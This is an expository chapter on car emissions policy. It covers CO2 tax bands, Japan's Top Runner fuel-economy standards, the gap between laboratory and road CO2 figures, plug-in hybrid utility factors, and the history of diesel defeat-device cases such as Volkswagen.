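A diesel engine gets more work from its fuel than a petrol engine, so a diesel car usually emits less CO2 per kilometre than a similar petrol car. But a diesel engine burns its fuel with excess air at high pressure and temperature, which produces nitrogen oxides. The excess oxygen in the exhaust stops the type of catalytic converter ordinarily used in petrol cars from removing them. One of these oxides, nitrogen dioxide, irritates the lungs, mainly in people who live near busy roads.

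Ireland's reform shows how strongly CO2 bands can favour diesel. The registration tax on a two-litre diesel car emitting 139 grams of CO2 per kilometre would have fallen from 30% before July 2008 to 16% afterwards. The tax on a 1.6-litre petrol version of the same car, emitting 165 grams, would have fallen only from 25% to 24%.

The diesel share of new cars in Ireland rose from under 30% in 2007 to over 70% in 2012. In western Europe as a whole it rose only from about 53% to 55%, so a general improvement in diesel engines cannot explain most of the Irish increase. The role of CO2 taxes is less clear elsewhere, because many countries had long taxed diesel fuel less than petrol. Most new cars sold in France were already diesels before 2008.

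European limits at the time let a new diesel emit 0.25 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre and a petrol car 0.08, though many diesels emitted far more than their limit on real roads. Over 200,000 kilometres, the diesel in the example would save 5.2 tonnes of CO2 and could legally emit 34 kilograms more nitrogen oxides. Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on where people drive the car, but a tax on CO2 alone does not count the nitrogen oxides. Britain did charge diesels more from 2001, but by no more than £10 a year.

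Durrmeyer (2019) simulated the French car market with and without the feebate and found the same trade-off, with lower average carbon emissions but more local air pollution. The pollution rose least where it was already worst, which somewhat limits the damage. This failure differs from tuning a car to pass a notch, because buyers and makers did reduce the carbon emissions that the tax measured. Some of their changes, however, increased local pollution, which the tax left out.

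### Lowering the bands

As cars emit less CO2, they move into lower bands, and a government that doesn't tighten the bands loses revenue and, under a feebate, pays more rebates. The French government designed its scheme to break even, but the scheme lost €285 million in 2008. The ICCT puts the average loss over the first three years at about €300 million a year, and attributes this partly to carmakers who targeted the thresholds between bands.

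France announced at the start that it would lower the thresholds by 5 grams every two years, but this proved too slow. In January 2010 it lowered them as planned and also cut the main rebates from €1,000, €700 and €200 to €700, €500 and €100. It later adjusted the scale every year and made the steps smaller. In 2017 it replaced the steps in the charge with a continuous scale between 126 and 190 grams, so that each gram saved in that range reduced the charge.

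A continuous scale solves the problem of notches, but the government still has to keep moving the point where the charge starts. By March 2025 France had lowered that point to 113 grams of CO2 per kilometre, from just over 160 in 2008, even though it had switched to a test that gives higher readings. It also had to widen the range of vehicles covered. SUVs had always counted as cars, but pickups with a second row of seats were not subject to the charge until 2019.

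Ireland had similar trouble with revenue. By 2011 about nine in ten new cars fell into its two lowest bands. The government raised the annual tax on the lowest band from €104 to €160 in 2012 and divided that band into five the following year. Drivers who had bought low-emission cars because of the tax then had to pay more tax on them.

Britain eventually stopped basing most of its annual car tax on CO2. In 2015 the Chancellor, George Osborne, said that under existing plans, by 2017 no tax would be due on over three quarters of new cars in their first year. For cars registered from April 2017, CO2 affects only the first year's payment. After that, owners of petrol and diesel cars pay the same flat rate, with a supplement for expensive cars, and owners of electric cars have also paid the flat rate since April 2025. The flat rate protects revenue as cars emit less CO2, but it gives used-car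 buyers no reason to choose a cleaner car.

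## Standards set by the best product on the market: Japan's Top Runner program

France lowered its CO2 thresholds repeatedly as cars improved, and each time officials had to decide how far to lower them. Japan's Top Runner program starts from the most efficient product already on sale and uses it to set the average efficiency that every large manufacturer must reach some years later. The program began with 11 kinds of product, including cars and air conditioners, and has since grown to 32, according to Kim (2025) in *Top Runner Approach for home appliances and equipment in Japan*.

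Japan had set efficiency standards for cars, refrigerators and air conditioners since its Energy Conservation Law of 1979. According to the government's guide, *Top Runner Program* (2015), officials chose those early targets somewhat arbitrarily, using information from manufacturers, and the savings could be disappointing. In June 1998, with greenhouse gas goals to meet under the Kyoto Protocol, Japan revised the law to introduce Top Runner.

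### From the best model to a target

Officials choose widely used products that consume a lot of energy and still need to improve. A working group divides each product into classes, using a property that affects energy use and matters to buyers, such as the size of a television screen or the weight of a car. With the industry's help, it measures the models on sale and finds the most efficient one in each class. It leaves out "specialty goods", such as custom-made products and technologies with a very small market share.

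The group then adds an allowance for the progress it expects and picks a target year three to ten years ahead, so makers have time to redesign their products. The process usually takes about a year and a half from proposal to law.

A maker can go on selling models that miss the target, as long as its average in the class reaches it. For cars this is a harmonic average weighted by sales, which averages the fuel burned, as the American gas guzzler formula does. The 2010 target for petrol cars weighing 1,266 to 1,515 kilograms was 13.0 kilometres per litre (km/l). Suppose a maker sold 60,000 of them at 12 km/l and 40,000 at 15. Its average was

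100,000 / (60,000/12 + 40,000/15) = 13.04 km/l

and it just complied. Most other countries set a minimum instead and can stop sales of any product below it. A minimum has to be low enough for every useful product to reach, whereas an average can be much more demanding.

After the target year, the government sends makers a questionnaire about their sales and efficiency. If a large maker has fallen far short of its target, the minister recommends improvements, publicises the recommendation if the maker ignores it, and may then order the maker to comply. The fine is at most 1 million yen, less than $10,000 in 2019, so a carmaker has more to fear from the publicity. bigEE, an information service on energy efficiency, reports that the government had not publicly named any maker by 2012. Either the threat works well or makers can comfortably meet the targets.

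### Expected and actual gains

Kim compares the improvement the government expected with what happened.

| Product | Period | Expected gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 1995 to 2010 | 22.8% | 48.8% |
| Refrigerators | 2005 to 2010 | 21.0% | 43.0% |
| Televisions | 2008 to 2012 | 37.0% | 60.6% |
| Small wall-mounted air conditioners | 2005 to 2010 | 22.4% | 16.3% |

The percentages for cars and appliances are not directly comparable, because the car figure is a gain in distance per litre and the refrigerator figure is a cut in electricity use. A car that goes 48.8% further on a litre burns about 33% less fuel per kilometre.

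The government expected its 2015 car targets to raise average fuel economy to 16.8 km/l, 23.5% above the 2004 level. The 2020 target was 20.3 km/l, 24.1% above 2009, and the average new car reached that by about 2013. ICCT's *Japan 2030 Fuel Economy Standards* (2019) gives the latest target as 25.4 km/l in 2030, 32.4% above 2016. Japan changed its laboratory test between some of these targets, so the km/l figures are not all directly comparable.

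### Were the targets too easy?

The industry reached the target seven years early, so by the end the target cannot have been forcing the average car to improve. Part of the reason is how officials chose the best car. *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation* (Ito and Sallee, 2014) notes that officials left out cars with alternative powertrains. Hybrids, which combine a petrol engine with an electric motor, therefore didn't raise the target but did count towards a maker's average. In the 2015 standard, cars of 1,311 to 1,420 kilograms had a target of 15.8 km/l. If a fifth of a maker's cars in that class were hybrids that achieved 30 km/l, the rest needed to average only 14.1 km/l.

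Top Runner can't have caused all of the 48.8% improvement that occurred while it was running. From 2009 the government also subsidised cars that met the 2015 standard early, and buyers wanted lower fuel bills regardless of the program.

But not all the targets were easy. Small air conditioners missed the expected gain for 2010, although a shift in which models people bought could explain some of the shortfall. Stricter air-conditioner standards take effect in spring 2027, and makers say they need larger heat exchangers and better compressors to meet them. Japan Today's *Japan household air conditioner prices to rise as makers meet new standards* reports that Daikin, the largest maker, plans to charge 20% to 30% more for the new models. Buyers rushed to buy the older models, and shipments in the first nine months of 2026 were 22.5% higher than a year earlier. Higher copper and aluminium prices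 account for some of the price increases, but the standards are clearly having an effect, since they are already changing the hardware.

The best evidence that the original targets were costly for carmakers comes from vehicle weight. Carmakers went to some trouble to qualify for looser targets by changing their cars' weight, and they would have had little reason to do so if meeting the original targets had cost them nothing.

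### Looser targets for heavier cars

Economists call a rule like Japan's an attribute-based standard, because the target depends on a property that the government is not trying to change. It has the form

e ≥ σ(a) + κ

where e is the car's fuel economy, a is its weight and κ sets the overall strictness. The function σ falls as weight rises, so a heavier car has a lower target. American rules use a car's footprint, the rectangle between its wheels, instead of its weight.

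The guide defends varying the target with size, using televisions as an example. If all sets from 15 to 21 inches shared one target, it would be based on a 15-inch model, and no 21-inch model could match that electricity use. Makers would have to stop selling large sets. A target that varies with size also spreads the cost of compliance more evenly. Under a single target, small cars might pass unchanged while large cars needed very expensive changes.

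The disadvantage is that makers can change the attribute. Regulators in Japan and the United States fitted their targets to the relation between fuel economy and size in the cars already on sale. In Ito and Sallee's model, targets should follow that relation only if makers cannot respond by changing the size of their cars. If they can, the targets should vary less with size. Heavier cars also tend to last longer and so burn more fuel over their lives, which is a reason to make their targets stricter.

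### Cars just above each weight step

Japan's older standards fell in steps, so each weight boundary was a notch. These were the 2010 targets for petrol cars around the middle of the range:

| Weight (kg) | Target (km/l) |
|---|---|
| 1,016 to 1,265 | 16.0 |
| 1,266 to 1,515 | 13.0 |
| 1,516 to 1,765 | 10.5 |
| 1,766 to 2,015 | 8.9 |

A maker that raised a car's weight from 1,510 to 1,520 kilograms could let it burn 24% more fuel per kilometre under the standard, but adding another 100 kilograms would not have raised the limit further.

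*The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation* (Ito and Sallee, 2018) tests whether carmakers used these steps. The working paper describes the data, which cover every version of every new car on sale in Japan from 2001 to 2013, about 1,100 to 1,700 a year. Ito and Sallee sorted the cars into 10-kilogram bins and fitted a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the bins at the steps. The curve estimates how many cars would have had each weight if the target had not depended on weight.

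There were 3.75 times as many cars at 1,520 kilograms as the curve predicted, and 8.5 times as many at 2,020 kilograms. When the government introduced new steps in 2009, the clusters moved to the new boundaries. The rule seems to be the only plausible explanation for why 1,520 kilograms was a popular weight in one period and 1,540 and 1,660 were popular in the next.

Ito and Sallee estimate that makers added weight to about 10% of models, by 110 kilograms on average, or roughly a tenth of the car's weight. They assume that no car moved up by more than one step, so their estimate of the added weight is probably too low. They also count models rather than sales, so the share of cars on the road with added weight could be higher or lower.

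The 2009 subsidy provided a second test. Buyers received about $1,000 if the model met the 2015 target for its weight. Ito and Sallee matched 675 models sold in both 2008 and 2012, and found that most of the ordinary cars that newly qualified had become more fuel-efficient and heavier. Kei cars, a class of very small cars, mostly became more fuel-efficient and slightly lighter. Their target fell only from 21.0 to 20.5 km/l over most of their weight range, so adding weight made it barely easier to meet.

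### The cost of the added weight

The extra weight works against the rule's purpose, because heavier cars use more fuel, and it makes cars more dangerous to other people in a crash. Ito and Sallee combine their figure of 110 extra kilograms with an estimate that 454 extra kilograms raise the probability that a car is involved in a death by 0.09 percentage points over its life. At $9.3 million per life, that comes to about $2,000 for each car that gained weight. If 10% of the 5 million new cars sold each year gained weight, the annual cost is about $1.0 billion, and each year's cars cause roughly 100 additional deaths over their lifetimes. The calculation is rough because it treats a share of models as a share of sales and depends on one estimate of how weight affects fatal crashes.

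To estimate the wider cost, Ito and Sallee used the redesigns that followed the subsidy to infer the cost of changing a car's weight or fuel consumption. They then simulated three policies that each cut average fuel consumption by 0.76 litres per 100 kilometres.

| Policy | Cost per car | Part due to changed weight |
|---|---|---|
| Target that depends on weight | $1,843 | $524 |
| Same target for all cars | $3,590 | $0 |
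| Same target, with tradable credits | $731 | $0 |

Credit trading lets a maker that beats the target sell its surplus to one that misses it, so improvements happen where they are cheapest. The weight-based standard is much better than a uniform standard without trading, but much worse than a uniform standard with trading. In another version of the model, all dollar figures roughly double but the ranking stays the same. The published study estimates that the weight-based standard costs about twice as much as a uniform standard with trading, according to the University of Chicago's summary by High (2018), *Size-based standards incentivize automakers to increase size of cars, study finds*.

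The simulation exaggerates the advantage of weight-based targets over a uniform one because it requires every model to comply separately. Under the real Japanese rules, a maker could average fuel economy across its cars and use a surplus in one weight class to cover a deficit in another. That averaging would already have made a uniform standard cheaper to meet.

Japan removed the steps in its 2030 standard. ICCT gives the new target for a car weighing M kilograms, up to 2,759, as

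30.65 − 0.000852M − 0.00000247M²

in km/l. A 1,500-kilogram car has a target of 23.8, and adding 10 kilograms lowers it by less than 0.1, compared with 2.5 at the old step. Adding 110 kilograms would allow the car about 4% more fuel. But engineers commonly reckon that 10% more weight raises fuel consumption by 4% to 7%, so the car would also burn about 3% to 5% more. The maker would gain little or nothing, and the remaining incentive to add weight should be weak.

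### Deciding which product is the best

Top Runner bases its standards on the best product already on sale, so officials don't have to guess from scratch what engineers could achieve. They still have to forecast the progress allowance, and for the 2030 standard they interviewed manufacturers about technologies in development. They also assumed that 20% of new cars would be electric or plug-in hybrid. ICCT calculates that with this share, conventional cars need to improve by 22.8% instead of 32.4%. If people buy fewer electric cars than assumed, the standard will be considerably harder to meet.

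A maker also has some reason to hold back its best model until officials have finished their survey, since that model could raise the target for everything else it sells. There is little public evidence that makers do this, and a maker that delays loses sales and the chance to impose a difficult target on its rivals. For the 2030 targets, officials started from the most efficient 5% of cars in each group, so any single model matters less.

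Negotiation over the classes probably matters more. *Energy Efficiency Standards for Japanese Appliances* lists industry associations, academics and consumer groups among the members of the committees that set the standards. The committees must decide whether a feature deserves its own class and whether a new technology is too rare to count. These decisions can weaken a target as much as a small progress allowance would, as the treatment of hybrids shows.

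Even a neutral committee could set a poor target. APEC's *Household Appliances in Japan and the Philippines* warns that the most efficient product may be a poor guide to what is technically and economically feasible, and that the program encourages incremental improvements over innovation. The target can be too strict if the best model is an expensive niche product, and will be too lax if the whole industry has neglected efficiency.

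The method also needs a measurement that everyone trusts. Slides published by APEC report that in 2009, 150 manufacturers checked the energy labels on their own products and found some that mistakenly overstated performance. In 2016 Mitsubishi Motors admitted that it had overstated the fuel economy of its kei cars. A false figure does more damage under Top Runner than under a fixed limit, because it can raise the next target for honest firms as well as help the cheat comply.

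The target is based on what firms already sell and not on how much harm the product does, so it would be the same whether a tonne of CO2 did $10 of damage or $500. The program also doesn't limit how large a car people choose. The average model in Ito and Sallee's data weighed 1,241 kilograms in 2001 and 1,477 in 2013, though these averages aren't weighted by sales and the rule explains only part of the increase. Under the 2030 standard, a driver who replaces a 1,000-kilogram car with a 1,500-kilogram one will burn about 15% more fuel per kilometre if both cars exactly meet their targets.

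## Laboratory test cycles and the gap to the road

The gas guzzler tax, Europe's CO2 bands and Japan's Top Runner targets all depend on laboratory measurements of fuel use or CO2. Random errors in such measurements do little harm, as Jacobsen and colleagues found with American fuel economy ratings. But in Europe the errors mostly favoured carmakers and grew over time. New cars registered in 2001 emitted about 8% more CO2 on the road than their official figures, and those registered in 2017 emitted about 39% more.

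### How a car gets its official figure

During the test, the car stands with its driven wheels on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that resist the wheels as air and friction would on a road. The laboratory first has to know how strong this resistance, called the road load, should be. Suarez, Komnos and colleagues (2023), in *2025 and 2030 CO2 emission targets for Light Duty Vehicles*, describe the most popular way to find out, the coast-down. Engineers bring the car to 130 kilometres an hour on a test track, let it roll, and time how long it takes to slow through each range of speeds. If a 1,500-kilogram car takes 8 seconds to slow from 105 to 95 kilometres an hour, the resistance in that range is about

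1,500 × (10 ÷ 3.6) ÷ 8 = 521 newtons

where dividing by 3.6 converts kilometres an hour to metres per second. If the car takes 9 seconds, the resistance is 463 newtons, or 11% less. The engineers fit a curve to the results,

F = f₀ + f₁v + f₂v²

where F is the force and v the speed, and enter the three coefficients into the dynamometer.

A driver then follows the speed trace, a line on a screen that gives the required speed at every second, while instruments measure the CO2 in the exhaust. Under the NEDC, which dates from the 1970s, the trace lasted about 20 minutes and covered 11 kilometres with gentle acceleration. The WLTP, which began to replace it in 2017, covers 23 kilometres and includes harder acceleration.

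The laboratory corrects a WLTP result for any departure from the speed trace and for energy that the battery supplied or absorbed. It also adjusts the result to 14°C, the average European temperature. The maker then declares an official value, which cannot be lower than the corrected measurement and must be at least 1% higher if the maker ran only one test.

Carmakers test the version of a car that needs the most energy to complete the cycle, and usually the one that needs the least. They calculate emissions for the other versions by assuming that emissions rise in a straight line with energy between the two. Suppose the extremes need 12 and 14 megajoules and emit 130 and 150 grams per kilometre. A version with a sunroof and wide tyres that needs 13.5 megajoules gets an official figure of 145 grams.

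### What the old test allowed

The NEDC left many of these choices to the carmaker. The table gives rough values for a hypothetical 1,400-kilogram petrol car that burns 6 litres per 100 kilometres.

| Choice under the NEDC | Reduction in the official figure |
|---|---|
| Declare less CO2 than the laboratory measured | Up to 4% |
| Give one car's result to similar cars that emit more | 0 to 4% |
| Test the car at 100 kilograms below its weight on the road | 3% to 5% |
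| Lower the road load by 10% with an ideal coast-down | 5% to 6% |
| Start the test with a full battery | About 3% |

The 4% figures were limits in the rules. The other values are estimates from simple physics and would differ from car to car. The weight estimate uses the engineers' rule of thumb that 10% less weight saves 4% to 7% of the fuel. A maker could lower the measured road load by choosing a smooth track, a warm, windless day and tyres that roll easily. Overcoming the road load takes about two thirds of the engine's work in this test, so cutting it by 10% saves nearly 7% of the work and slightly less of the fuel. A car that draws 150 watts from its battery for 20 minutes uses 0.05 kilowatt-hours. Generating that on board would take about 0.02 litres of petrol, or 3% of what the car burns over the test.

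These effects multiply. If a maker declared 4% less than it measured and got the middle value from every other choice, a car that should have tested at 150 grams would have an official figure of about 124, a gap of 21%. Other rules could also lower the official figure. Laboratories could run the test at up to 30°C, and a warm engine burns less fuel. The test also grouped cars into weight classes, so a car with a reference mass of 1,305 kilograms was tested as if it weighed 1,250, while a car one kilogram heavier was tested at 1,360.

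None of these choices required illegal software that recognises the test, so inspectors and penalties could not have stopped them. Some of the gap would exist even if makers made none of them. *Fuel consumption and CO2 emissions from passenger cars in Europe*, a review of the causes, confirms that driving style, traffic and a car's equipment strongly affect fuel use. No single laboratory routine can reproduce all of that. But these factors cannot easily explain why the gap grew so much.

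### Measuring the gap

The best-known record of the gap is the ICCT's series of annual reports. The sixth, *From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Díaz et al., 2019), combined data on about 1.3 million cars from 15 sources in eight countries. The sources were company fuel cards, leasing firms, motoring magazines and websites where drivers log their fuel. For each car, the researchers calculated the difference between actual and official fuel use per kilometre as a percentage of the official figure.

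Drivers who log their fuel are volunteers, and they may drive more carefully than most people or be more annoyed about their fuel bills. Tietge and colleagues assume that any such bias stays constant over time, in which case it would affect the size of the gap but not its growth. The gap grew in every sample, including those from fuel cards, which makes the assumption plausible. Matching cars to their official figures added some error. For Spritmonitor.de, a German website where drivers log their fuel, using the official figures that drivers typed in instead of the ICCT's changed the annual averages by up to 5 percentage points, far less than the total rise.

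The timing suggests that carmakers contributed to the gap. It grew faster after 2007, as CO2 standards approached, and an earlier report in the series found that it jumped when a maker redesigned a model. If worse traffic or faster driving had been the cause, the gap should have grown for old designs as well. But a redesign can also add equipment that happens to work better in the test than on the road. Stop-start systems, which switch the engine off when the car is stationary, saved a lot of fuel in the NEDC because the car stood still for about a quarter of the test.

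The gap stopped growing after 2015. The ICCT suggests three reasons: carmakers faced little pressure before the next targets in 2020, outsiders were watching more closely, and sales of diesels, which tended to have larger gaps, were falling.

### How much of the improvement was real

Official CO2 emissions from the average new European car fell by 30% between 2001 and 2017, from 170 to 119 grams per kilometre. Adding each year's gap between official and real-world emissions gives about 184 and 165 grams, a fall of only 10%. By this rough calculation, nearly two thirds of the measured improvement did not occur on the road. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) estimates that official emissions fell by 26% between 2009 and 2020, while real-world emissions fell by 12%.

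*Abatement Strategies and the Cost of Environmental Regulation* (Reynaert, 2021) uses data on European car sales from 1998 to 2011. The introduction of the EU standard coincided with a 14% fall in official emissions. Reynaert attributes the fall to better technology and gaming of the test, rather than to smaller cars or a shift in sales towards cleaner models. In Reynaert's model, the standard missed its emissions target and did not make society better off.

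Tietge and colleagues put the unexpected fuel cost at about €400 a year for an average customer. That figure compares the fuel bill with the label, so it doesn't measure how much buyers lost because the test was inaccurate. Under an accurate test, the maker would have sold a different car, with more fuel-saving technology and a higher price.

Reynaert and James Sallee made this comparison in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (2021). Gaming harms buyers by misleading them about fuel costs, but it also saves carmakers money, which competition can force them to pass on to buyers. Suppose honest compliance adds €800 to the cost of a car and saves the buyer €500 in fuel, while gaming costs the maker €100. If the price falls by the full €700 difference, the buyer is €200 better off despite the extra fuel. A misled buyer may still choose the wrong model, which reduces the gain.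 In the paper's simulations of the European market, the benefit to buyers from lower prices outweighed the harm from misleading information under a wide range of assumptions. The loss then falls on people outside the sale who are harmed by the additional CO2.

The gap also differs between makers. Díaz and colleagues found that in cars registered from 2021 to 2023, excluding plug-in hybrids, the gap averaged 9% for Toyota and 26% for Renault and Fiat. Two cars with the same official figure of 120 grams could therefore emit 131 and 151 on the road. A regulator could allow for a uniform gap by lowering the target, but a lower target would still treat these two cars as equal.

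### The new test, fuel meters and checks on used cars

The WLTP closed several of the NEDC's loopholes. It counts optional equipment and some load in the car's weight, corrects for the battery and the temperature, and no longer lets a maker declare less than it measured. For cars registered in Germany in 2018, the fuel consumption drivers logged exceeded NEDC figures by an average of 30% and WLTP figures by about 8%. The change raised the official figures without making any car cleaner, so legislators had to convert the targets. The Commission assumed an average increase of 21%.

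The second fix was to measure fuel use on the road. Since 2021, every new petrol, diesel or plug-in hybrid car sold in the EU has had to carry a device that records its lifetime fuel use and distance. Manufacturers collect the readings wirelessly or when the car is serviced, and since May 2023 member states have also had to collect them at roadworthiness inspections. New models approved under the Euro 7 rules, which began to apply on 29 November 2026, have to transmit the data wirelessly.

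The European Commission's *Commission report under Article 12(3) of Regulation (EU) 2019/631* (2024) gives the first results, for cars registered in 2021. Petrol cars emitted an average of 180 grams of CO2 per kilometre against an official 145, a gap of 23.7%. Diesels emitted 181 grams against 153, a gap of 18.1%. When the Commission gave more weight to cars driven farther, the gaps fell to 20.4% and 16.7%, which better reflect the total additional CO2.

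These first results covered only 7.2% of the cars registered that year, and Ford's German subsidiary and Mercedes-Benz together supplied 43% of the data. The petrol and diesel cars in the sample were also about 7% heavier than average. Díaz and colleagues used readings from about 42% of the 2021 cars, weighted each car to match registrations, and found a combined gap of 18% instead of the Commission's 21%. The gap rose to 19% for cars registered in 2023, though the sample for that year was much smaller.

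German drivers' logs show a gap of only about 12% for 2023. Company cars probably account for much of the difference, since they make up around 60% of new European registrations but are rare in these logs, and earlier reports found larger gaps for them. In the same logs, the WLTP gap rose from about 8% in 2018 and levelled off in 2024, growing much more slowly than the gap under the NEDC. The newest data, which the European Environment Agency published in September 2026, cover 9.0 million cars registered from 2021 to 2024.

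National authorities must also test cars already in use to verify their official WLTP figures, and they can use the on-board data to decide which models to check. Such a test can catch a maker whose ordinary cars perform worse than the one it sent to the laboratory. It cannot remove a gap that arises because people drive differently from the test. (Separate road tests cover nitrogen oxides.)

None of these readings yet affects whether a maker meets its CO2 target. EU law requires the Commission to assess by 2026 whether it could adjust each maker's results from 2030 to stop the gap from growing. Díaz and colleagues want the adjustment to begin in 2027 and to lower a maker's target in proportion to its excess emissions. If a maker's gap grew from 18% to 22%, for example, a target of 93.6 grams would become about 90.5. That would remove the reward for widening the gap but leave the original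 18% uncorrected.

### Plug-in hybrids and the utility factor

A plug-in hybrid has a battery that its owner can charge from the mains and an engine for when the battery runs low. Its emissions depend on how often the owner charges it, which no laboratory can measure. The test therefore measures both modes and combines them using a utility factor, the assumed share of distance driven in battery mode:

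official CO2 = U × B + (1 − U) × E

Here U is the utility factor, B is the CO2 per kilometre in battery mode and E is the CO2 per kilometre once the battery is depleted. Suppose a car emits nothing in battery mode and 160 grams per kilometre once the battery is depleted. Its official figure is 24 grams per kilometre with a utility factor of 85%, and 115 grams with a utility factor of 28%.

The measured share is close to the second value. Particle.news' *Real-World Data Show Plug-In Hybrids Use About Four Times the Fuel Claimed* reports that an analysis of about one million plug-in hybrids, led by the German research institute Fraunhofer ISI, found that they drove only about 25% to 31% of their distance on electricity. Even when running mainly on their batteries, they burned about 3 litres per 100 kilometres, because the engine often starts to help the motor. In a petrol hybrid, this emits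 about 68 grams of CO2 per kilometre in a mode that the example above treats as clean.

| Year of registration | Official CO2 (g/km) | CO2 on the road (g/km) | Difference (g/km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 40 | 139 | 100 |
| 2023 | 28 | 138 | 110 |
| 2024 | 24 | 145 | 121 |

The 2021 figures come from the Commission. The later ones come from *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*, an analysis of European Environment Agency data by the environmental campaign group T&E. The ratio of road emissions to official emissions rose from 3.5 to 6, but this exaggerates the change because the official figure fell. The difference in grams rose by about a fifth. Larger batteries probably explain much of the fall in official emissions, since a longer electric range earns a higher utility factor whether or not the owner charges the car more. T&E calculates that the 2024 plug-ins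 emitted only 14% less than conventional cars.

Díaz and colleagues estimate that, excluding fully electric cars, official emissions from new cars fell by 16% between 2018 and 2023, while real emissions fell by 1%. The gap between official and real emissions for conventional cars changed by only a few percentage points over that period, so plug-in hybrids must account for much of the difference.

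In 2023 the EU adopted a correction in two stages. The regulation calculates the utility factor from the car's electric range using a fixed curve, which it stretches by a scaling distance. A larger scaling distance gives a lower factor for the same range. For a car with an electric range of 80 kilometres, no emissions in battery mode and 160 grams otherwise, the formula gives these results:

| Rule | Scaling distance (km) | Utility factor | Official CO2 (g/km) |
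|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 800 | 87% | 22 |
| First stage, from 2025 | 2,200 | 59% | 66 |
| Second stage, planned for 2027 | 4,260 | 38% | 99 |

Even the second stage assumes more electric driving than the on-board data show. It was due to begin for newly approved models on 29 November 2026, but the day before, the Commission proposed to delay it. *EU Freezes Tougher Plug-In Hybrid Emissions Rules Until 2030* (Potter) reports that plug-ins with a range of at least 80 kilometres would keep the 2025 factors until January 2030. After that, the Commission would update the factors regularly from real driving data. A committee of member states is due to vote on 8 December, according to *Good on Paper* (LeRaffl, 2026).

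The Commission says the delay would provide continuity and reduce paperwork for makers. Makers can also fairly object that they control battery size but not whether drivers plug the car in. T&E replies that the utility factor exists to make official emissions match real ones, and that weakening it lets makers delay investment in fully electric cars. Drivers' behaviour is a reason to debate who should be held responsible for the extra emissions, but it does not make a high utility factor more accurate.

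The proposal would also create a notch at 80 kilometres. A newly approved car like the one in the table would count as 66 grams with a range of 80 kilometres and about 100 grams with a range of 79. The EU fines a maker €95 per registered car for each gram by which its fleet average exceeds its target. For a maker already over its target, that one kilometre of range would be worth about €3,200 per car.

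## Defeat devices: software that recognises the test

A defeat device is hardware or software that weakens a vehicle's emission controls outside the conditions of the official test. It is unlawful, unlike most of the choices that lowered European CO2 figures under the NEDC. The best-documented cases involve diesel engines and nitrogen oxides (NOx). Controlling NOx uses extra fuel or wears out expensive parts, so a manufacturer can gain by doing it only during laboratory tests.

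### What the law forbids

American rules define a defeat device as a control that makes the emission system less effective in conditions that drivers can reasonably expect in normal use. The European Union's definition, in a 2007 regulation, is very similar but adds examples of what the device might sense, such as temperature or engine speed. Neither definition requires the device to recognise a test.

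Both laws allow exceptions. A device is lawful if the official test substantially includes the conditions in which it operates, or if it operates only as needed to start the engine. The United States also exempts emergency vehicles. The most disputed exception covers protection against damage or accident. In the EU, that protection must also serve the safe operation of the vehicle. Engines sometimes need protection, but ordinary use wears out every engine, so if wear counted as damage, a maker could justify almost any reduction in exhaust cleaning.

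### The truck engines of the 1990s

In October 1998, seven makers of heavy diesel engines, which together held 95% of the American market, settled charges that they had sold about 1.3 million engines with defeat devices. According to the Department of Justice's *DOJ, EPA Announce One Billion Dollar Settlement with Diesel Engine Industry* (1998), the engines met the limits in EPA's 20-minute test, but on the highway, software changed their settings and NOx emissions rose to as much as three times the limit. The government estimated the excess emissions at over 1.3 million tons in 1998.

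The companies paid $83.4 million in civil penalties, about $64 per engine, and agreed to spend far more on cleaner engines and other projects. They denied breaking the law and said EPA had known about their designs (Transport Topics, *Diesel Engine Makers Say EPA Knew About Designs and Test*). A later book, *Regulation by Litigation*, argues that EPA used the lawsuit to get emission cuts it could not get by making new rules. *Taking Enforcement on its Own Terms* replies that the case was ordinary enforcement. Because the companies settled, no court decided whether an engine that passed the only official test could still be illegal.

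EPA had already seen simpler defeat devices. From 1991 to 1995 General Motors built Cadillacs that burned a richer fuel mixture when the air conditioning was on. This fixed a stalling problem but raised carbon monoxide emissions above the limit. The official test didn't detect the excess because it was run with the air conditioning off. GM settled for $45 million in 1995, and Ford and Honda settled similar charges in June 1998.

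The truck settlement also required extra tests, and engineers at West Virginia University pioneered portable emissions testing as part of the settlement, according to Transport Topics' *Volkswagen Scandal Harkens Back to Truck Engine Makers’ 1998 Battle With EPA*. One of those engineers, David Carder, later led the team that caught Volkswagen.

### The West Virginia road tests

The ICCT commissioned the university to test three diesel cars on American roads. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) does not name the cars, but Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* identifies them as a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5. Each car carried a portable instrument that measured its exhaust on five Californian routes covering highways, city streets and a mountain road.

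| Car | NOx control | NOx on the road, relative to the limit | NOx in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jetta | Catalyst that stores NOx | 15 to 35 times | About half the limit |
| Passat | Urea injection | 5 to 20 times | Under 40% of the limit |
| BMW X5 | Urea injection | At or below it, but about 10 times on the mountain road | Not tested |

The California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's emissions regulator, produced the laboratory results by testing the same two Volkswagens on the official cycle. Faulty parts were therefore unlikely to explain the gap, and none of the cars had shown a fault code. Cold engines couldn't explain it either, because the road tests began with warm engines, which normally emit less NOx. The BMW showed that a diesel could meet the limit on most of the same routes.

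The Passat was also driven nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State. Its emissions averaged six times the limit over the trip, though it complied on flat stretches with the cruise control on. Thompson and colleagues confined their conclusions to the three cars and did not accuse anyone of cheating, since measuring a gap does not establish its cause.

CARB and EPA asked Volkswagen for an explanation. In December 2014 the company began a recall that it said would fix the problem, but the cars still emitted too much when CARB retested them in 2015. The agencies then refused to approve the 2016 diesels, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its cars contained defeat devices. CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* reported that roughly 482,000 cars in the United States were affected, with NOx emissions up to 40 times the limit. Cars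 with larger engines were added later, which brought the US total to about 590,000. Klier and Linn (2016), in *The VW scandal and evolving emissions regulations*, put the worldwide total at nearly 11 million.

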